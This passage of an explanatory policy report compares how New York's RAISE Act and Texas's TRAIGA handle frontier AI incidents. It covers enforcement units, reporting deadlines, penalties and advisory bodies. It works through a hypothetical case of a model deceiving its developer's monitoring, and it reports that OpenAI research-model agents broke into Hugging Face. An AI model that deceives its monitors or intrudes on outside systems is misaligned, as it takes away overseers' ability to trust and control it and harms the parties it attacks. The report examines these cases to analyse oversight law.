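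Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit on 17 November. The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act under Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The unit is part of that division and will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology, according to *Here's What My Office Did This Week*, from James's newsletter (2026). James said hiring was under way but did not say how many people she planned to hire.

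Besides its work on the RAISE Act, the unit will help enforce laws on chatbots that encounter suicidal users, chatbot features that may harm children, and the distribution of intimate images. Complaints about these harms may well be far more common than critical safety incidents. The unit will also lend technical expertise to investigators elsewhere in the office.

### The research center at Binghamton

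On the day the portal opened, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the state university system. She had announced the center in January, with $30 million from donors including Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda, according to Spangler (2026), in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*. More than 80 researchers will test advanced AI systems and safety frameworks on the Empire AI consortium's computers, according to Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State*. The researchers will examine whether systems are secure, can be manipulated, produce dangerous results or compromise privacy, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026).

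SUNY, the state university system, describes the center as an academic hub for technical research. It is not a regulator, and the RAISE Act gives it no role. Developers do not have to give it their models or act on its findings. The center can test publicly available models, and companies may volunteer others. Under the act, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a company could let the center test an unreleased model without first publishing a transparency report.

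The center might also help DIGIT interpret incident reports, which would be valuable to an office with few staff. But the act provides for sharing confidential reports only with "governmental entities", and it is unclear whether a research center at a public university qualifies.

### The invented incident in New York

If the company determines at 9:00 on Monday 1 March 2027 that its model has deceived its monitoring, its report to DIGIT is due by 9:00 on Thursday 4 March, 12 days before the California deadline. But if its engineers had seen enough to reasonably believe this by 18:00 on Friday 26 February, a cautious lawyer would want the report filed by 18:00 on Monday, nine hours after the formal determination, in case the deadline runs from the earlier time.

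If the company files nothing, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. If the company also makes a misleading public statement about the incident, and a court treats this as a subsequent violation, the maximum for both is $4 million, compared with $2 million in California. The act does not specify whether two violations in the same lawsuit count as a first and a second, so the company would probably argue for a lower penalty.

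Failure to register is penalized separately. If the company has also ignored the disclosure requirement since 1 January, it is 60 days late by the end of 1 March, and DIGIT can seek $60,000 plus the company's unpaid share of the office's costs.

If the company reports on time, DIGIT must review the report and consider sending it to James's office. The act does not expressly authorize DIGIT to inspect the company or demand its logs. The company's contact person must receive DIGIT's inquiries, but the act sets no deadline for answering them. The public may learn nothing until the yearly report in 2028.

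### Whether a financial regulator is the right choice

DFS has experience supervising large companies that are reluctant to disclose problems. The law firm Jones Walker points to the department's reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement. Its cybersecurity regulation already requires banks and insurers to report incidents within 72 hours, so DFS knows how to run a confidential reporting system with a short deadline. It also sees how new models affect the companies it regulates. This year it told banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful model can be a reason to update their risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. An early report from a developer could help DFS issue such warnings sooner.

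But much of the department's strength comes from its power to examine banks and revoke their licenses, and the RAISE Act does not give DIGIT those powers over AI developers. The department's experience with stolen customer data also does not prepare its staff to judge whether a model's deception has materially increased catastrophic risk. DFS still seems better suited to receive the reports than a disaster agency, mainly because it can write rules and charge the industry for the specialists it needs, though hiring them is up to the department.

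The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objects to a separate New York system, arguing in *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) that a second law so similar to California's adds friction without making the rules more coherent. The added burden seems small for incident reports, because the two states' forms require the same information and a company that meets New York's deadline can send the same text to Cal OES. The objection is stronger for registration and assessments, which California does not require.

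Choosing a financial regulator may also help states cooperate. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, published by the national security outlet Lawfare, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. He is especially concerned about models that companies use internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. Most of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were instances of an unreleased research model.

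The RAISE Act appears to allow New York's side of this, since it lets DIGIT send reports and summaries to other governmental entities and does not limit those entities to New York agencies. Confidentiality is the harder problem, because the act protects shared reports from disclosure under New York's records law but cannot override the records law of the state that receives them. DIGIT would need to check each state's exemptions before sending anything sensitive.

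New York might also share more information than it receives at first. SB 53 lets Cal OES share incident reports with "appropriate state agencies", which probably means California's own. Texas has no incident reports to share, but its attorney general could learn from New York about a dangerous model that companies don't have to report in Texas.

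## Facing an investigation in Texas: the attorney general and the Artificial Intelligence Council

An investigation under TRAIGA starts with a complaint from a member of the public. The attorney general then decides whether to demand information, allege a violation and sue. The Texas AI Council takes no part in these steps.

### What the attorney general must prove

The Texas Legislature attached a test of intent or purpose to each of TRAIGA's main bans:

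| Forbidden use of AI | Who must obey | What the attorney general must show |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm, harm to others or crime | Everyone | The developer or deployer intentionally aimed at this |
| Unlawful discrimination against a protected class | Everyone, with exceptions for insurers and banks that comply with their own industry's laws | Intent to discriminate |
| Impairing rights under the US Constitution | Everyone | This was the sole intent |
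| Producing child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes | Everyone | This was the sole intent |
| Sexual text conversations in which the system imitates a child | Everyone | The company intentionally developed or distributed such a system |
| Social scoring that leads, or may lead, to unfair treatment or a breach of rights | Government bodies | Intent to assign a score |
| Identifying individuals from biometric data or images gathered online, without consent | Government bodies | Identification was the purpose, and gathering the data would infringe a legal right |

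These tests put many harmful systems out of the attorney general's reach. If a chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide, the attorney general must also show that the company intentionally aimed at that kind of result. Carelessness is not enough, and knowing about the risk probably isn't either. "Sole intent" is even harder to prove. A general-purpose image generator has many lawful uses, so its maker could almost always point to another intention, even if thousands of people used the product to make illegal deepfakes.

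An important exception for private companies is that a breach of Texas's older biometric privacy law automatically counts as a breach of TRAIGA, and the attorney general does not have to prove that the company intended to harm anyone. The biometric law covers companies that capture fingerprints, voiceprints or face scans for commercial purposes without consent. It exempts the training and testing of AI models, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific person.

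Government agencies and health care providers can also break TRAIGA's disclosure rules without bad intent. The Department of Information Resources (DIR), the state's technology agency, has published a standard notice for public bodies. They do not have to send completed notices back for review, according to GovTech's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work*.

### From a complaint to a lawsuit

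TRAIGA lets the attorney general issue a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information, after receiving a complaint through an online form. Without such a complaint, the attorney general would have to rely on investigative powers in other laws. The act gave the attorney general until 1 September 2026 to post the form, eight months after the bans took effect. It also excuses state agencies from duties that the Legislature has not specifically funded.

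The form is for consumers, whom the act defines as Texas residents acting in an individual or household context. The definition excludes people acting in an employment context, so an engineer who reports her own employer might not qualify. She could argue that she was writing as a private resident, but TRAIGA has no whistleblower section to protect her from retaliation.

The attorney general can demand:

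- a high-level description of the system's purpose, intended use, deployment and benefits;
- the types of data that went into training it;
- high-level descriptions of its inputs and outputs;
- performance metrics and known limitations;
- a high-level description of monitoring after deployment and safeguards for users;
- any other relevant documents reasonably necessary for the investigation.

The last item may be the most useful, because emails and design documents might show what a company intended, which a high-level description seldom does. Cal OES and DIGIT have no comparable express power.

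If the attorney general concludes that a company has violated TRAIGA, he must notify it in writing and identify the provisions involved. He cannot sue before the 60th day after the notice. During this cure period, the company can avoid a lawsuit by correcting the violation and stating in writing that it has done so, supplied documents showing how, and changed its internal policies to prevent a repeat.

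### What a violation costs

A company that does not cure a violation faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 if the violation was curable, or $80,000 to $200,000 if the court considers it incurable. Breaking a promise made in the cure statement also carries a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000. The penalty for a continuing violation is $2,000 to $40,000 a day.

At $2,000 to $40,000 a day, a violation that continues for 30 days costs between $60,000 and $1.2 million, and the upper figure exceeds California's maximum for a single violation of SB 53. TRAIGA does not specify whether the daily penalty is added to the other penalties or whether the days of the cure period count. If those days count, a company that ignored a notice for 60 days could owe up to $2.4 million.

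The attorney general can also recover legal costs and ask a court for an injunction against further violations. He can seek an injunction, but not a penalty, over a system that nobody has deployed.

After a court finds a violation, a state agency can sanction a violator it has licensed if the attorney general recommends it. The agency can suspend or revoke the license, impose probation or add a penalty of up to $100,000. This could matter a great deal to a doctor, but TRAIGA does not require AI developers to hold a license.

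### Defenses

A company is not liable under TRAIGA when someone else uses its system in a forbidden way. This protects makers of general-purpose models whose customers violate the act. The act also presumes that a defendant used reasonable care, although the attorney general can rebut this. A defendant who believes in good faith that it has complied can ask for a quick ruling.

A company can also escape liability if it discovers its own violation through testing, through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred, or by following state agencies' guidelines. Discovery through an internal review also qualifies, but only if the company substantially complies with the Generative AI Profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, or with another nationally or internationally recognized risk-management framework.

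Following a framework is therefore not enough for a defense, because the company must also have discovered the violation through its review. But this part of the act does not require the company to fix or disclose what it finds. The feedback defense is especially loose, since a company could argue that the attorney general's own notice was feedback from a person who believed a violation had occurred. A court would probably reject this argument because it would leave little of the law to enforce.

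### AI cases under other Texas laws

No investigation or lawsuit under TRAIGA appears to have become public by early December 2026. Attorney General Ken Paxton brought his most prominent AI case under consumer-protection law instead, suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Collin County on 23 October. Paxton's office alleges that ChatGPT aided mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to commit suicide and made minors addicted.

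Texas wants the court to make OpenAI block minors from ChatGPT and have a court-appointed evaluator approve new models, as Klibanoff reported in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026). It also seeks $10,000 per violation, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026). If the court agreed to the evaluator, Texas would have a stronger check on OpenAI's releases than SB 53 or the RAISE Act provides.

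The allegation about suicide resembles TRAIGA's first ban, but consumer-protection law is easier to use. According to Bracewell and Syed in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026), Paxton's office reads the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act as letting the state sue over a deceptive statement even if no consumer saw it, relied on it or suffered harm. Under TRAIGA, the office would have to prove what OpenAI intended its system to do.

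Paxton has used the same approach against other technology companies. In May 2026 he sued Netflix, Meta and WhatsApp under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act and also began investigating Meta's AI-powered smart glasses, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026).

Private lawyers, including Ashley Keller and Tony Buzbee, represent Texas in the OpenAI case. Klibanoff notes that outside counsel handle much of Paxton's high-profile technology litigation, and her article does not mention an AI team inside his office. TRAIGA does not create one, whereas New York has its ASSET Unit.

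### A new attorney general

Nathan Johnson, a Democratic state senator, will replace Paxton as attorney general in January 2027. He defeated Mayes Middleton in November and will be the first Democrat to hold the office in almost 30 years, according to Klibanoff (2026), in *Nathan Johnson wins Texas attorney general's office in big upset*. Johnson was in the Senate when it passed TRAIGA 31 to 0, so he voted for the law he will enforce. He will inherit the OpenAI lawsuit and can pursue, settle or drop it.

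The change matters more than it would in a state with several AI regulators. TRAIGA gives private citizens no right to sue and overrides city and county rules on AI, so enforcement depends heavily on one elected official's priorities. OpenAI competes with Elon Musk, who was helping to fund Paxton's campaign for the US Senate. In October, Klibanoff reported that Texas had taken no action against Musk over sexual deepfakes made with his chatbot Grok, which California was investigating. This does not prove that Paxton chose his targets for political reasons, and he has pursued several other technology companies. But Texans who disagreed with his choices had no other state office to ask to enforce TRAIGA.

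### The Texas AI Council

Chapter 554 of the Business and Commerce Code, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Artificial Intelligence Council*, sets out the council's powers. The governor appoints three of the council's seven members and chooses the chair. The lieutenant governor and the speaker of the Texas House each appoint two members. All must be Texas residents with expertise in at least one of seven fields, including AI, privacy, ethics and public policy. No member has to be a technical expert on AI, but the council may set up an advisory board of specialists and hire staff.

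The Artificial Intelligence Council's tasks range from public safety to government efficiency. It must study how Texas regulates AI and publish the results, identify laws that hold back innovation, and train state agencies and local governments. It must also evaluate whether technology companies have undue influence over regulation, and whether they use AI to censor competitors or users. It may report to the Legislature on subjects such as legal liability and whether AI systems in Texas comply with state law.

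The council cannot issue binding rules or guidance, override a state agency or use any power that chapter 554 does not grant. The chapter does not let it demand documents, so the council would have to study a frontier developer using public information and whatever the company volunteered.

Appointments were still pending in the summer of 2026, when DIR's executive director, Tony Sauerhoff, updated his agency's board (GovTech, *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*), so the council had no members to meet or write a report. Governor Greg Abbott and the lieutenant governor both lost reelection in November (Klibanoff and Mahajan, *Democrats seize power in Texas, ending decades of GOP dominance*, 2026). If they don't fill the five council seats they appoint, their Democratic successors will. The delay matters because the Legislature holds regular sessions only every two years. The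 next begins in January 2027, and a council appointed that month would have little time to influence it.

Two bodies with similar names did receive members, but they are separate from the TRAIGA council. House Bill 2060 created an Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council in 2023 to review how state agencies used AI. State Representative Giovanni Capriglione and State Senator Tan Parker co-chaired it, according to TPPF, a conservative think tank in Texas. In 2025 Abbott appointed six state officials and two executives to a board that guides the state government's use of AI, according to StateScoop's *Texas governor names AI advisory board members* (2025).

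### Testing AI with some rules suspended

DIR provides the council's administrative support and runs TRAIGA's regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test AI systems without some of the licenses or registrations they would normally need. DIR, which works mostly on the state's own technology, had 250 employees on 1 May 2026, according to GovTech's *DIR Plan Highlights AI, Procurement and Cloud Expansion*.

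To join the program, a company describes its system, assesses the effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and explains how it would limit any harm. DIR and any agency that would normally regulate the activity must both approve. A test can last up to 36 months, or longer if DIR finds good cause. During that time, the attorney general and other agencies cannot punish the company for breaking a rule that the program has suspended. The program cannot suspend TRAIGA's own bans.

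Participants must send DIR quarterly reports on performance, risk reduction and user feedback. These reports are the closest TRAIGA comes to the regular risk summaries that California and New York require, but participation is voluntary. A frontier developer has little reason to join unless its product needs a license, as a medical or financial service might.

The council can recommend removing a participant whose system poses an undue risk to the public. It is also supposed to advise DIR on creating the program, but it cannot do so without members. Sauerhoff described work with six state agencies in the summer, but that work belongs to a separate sandbox for government, created under Senate Bill 1964.

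### The invented incident in Texas

If a company determines on Monday 1 March 2027 that its model has deceived the company's monitoring, it does not have to report this to Texas. A resident who reads about the incident could file a complaint, and Johnson could then demand documents, but the company would probably pay no penalty. Deceiving a developer's monitoring is not one of the uses TRAIGA forbids, and the model's behavior alone does not prove that anyone at the company had a forbidden intent. The company could also argue that it has not deployed the model, because only staff use it and TRAIGA does not define "deploy".

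Suppose instead that the company had released the model, and internal messages showed engineers had deliberately built it to encourage users to commit fraud. If Johnson sent a notice on 1 March, the company would have until Thursday 29 April to cure the violation, and he could sue from Friday 30 April. If the court found one incurable violation, the penalty would be $80,000 to $200,000, plus any daily penalties.

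On the original facts, a consumer-protection case is more plausible. Texas officials can read the frontier AI framework the company publishes under California's and New York's laws. If the framework promised monitoring the company did not carry out, Johnson could call the promise deceptive. If he kept Paxton's broad reading of the law, he would not need to find a Texan who had relied on the promise, though he may prefer a narrower reading.

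### Whether Texas should require reports

The argument for the Texas approach is that it spares developers needless filings. A company that has already reported an incident to Cal OES and DIGIT would gain nothing from filing a third report in Texas, and the state would need staff to read it. TRAIGA also lets companies experiment without having to decide whether each strange result meets a legal definition.

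The opposing argument is that Texas may not learn about a danger until someone has been hurt. Consumers can complain about a chatbot they use, but they cannot observe a model that runs only inside a laboratory. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, members of DIR's board asked Sauerhoff whether AI had breached state systems. According to GovTech, he knew of no breach, but TRAIGA does not require developers to file incident reports that he could have checked.

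The cost to companies is a weak reason not to require reports, since Texas could ask for a copy of what a developer sends to New York. Finding someone to interpret the reports would be harder. The attorney general's office mainly brings cases after a violation, and the council is only advisory. Texas Cyber Command, a new agency that is taking over cybersecurity work from DIR, would be better suited to receive them, provided it hired people who understand frontier models.
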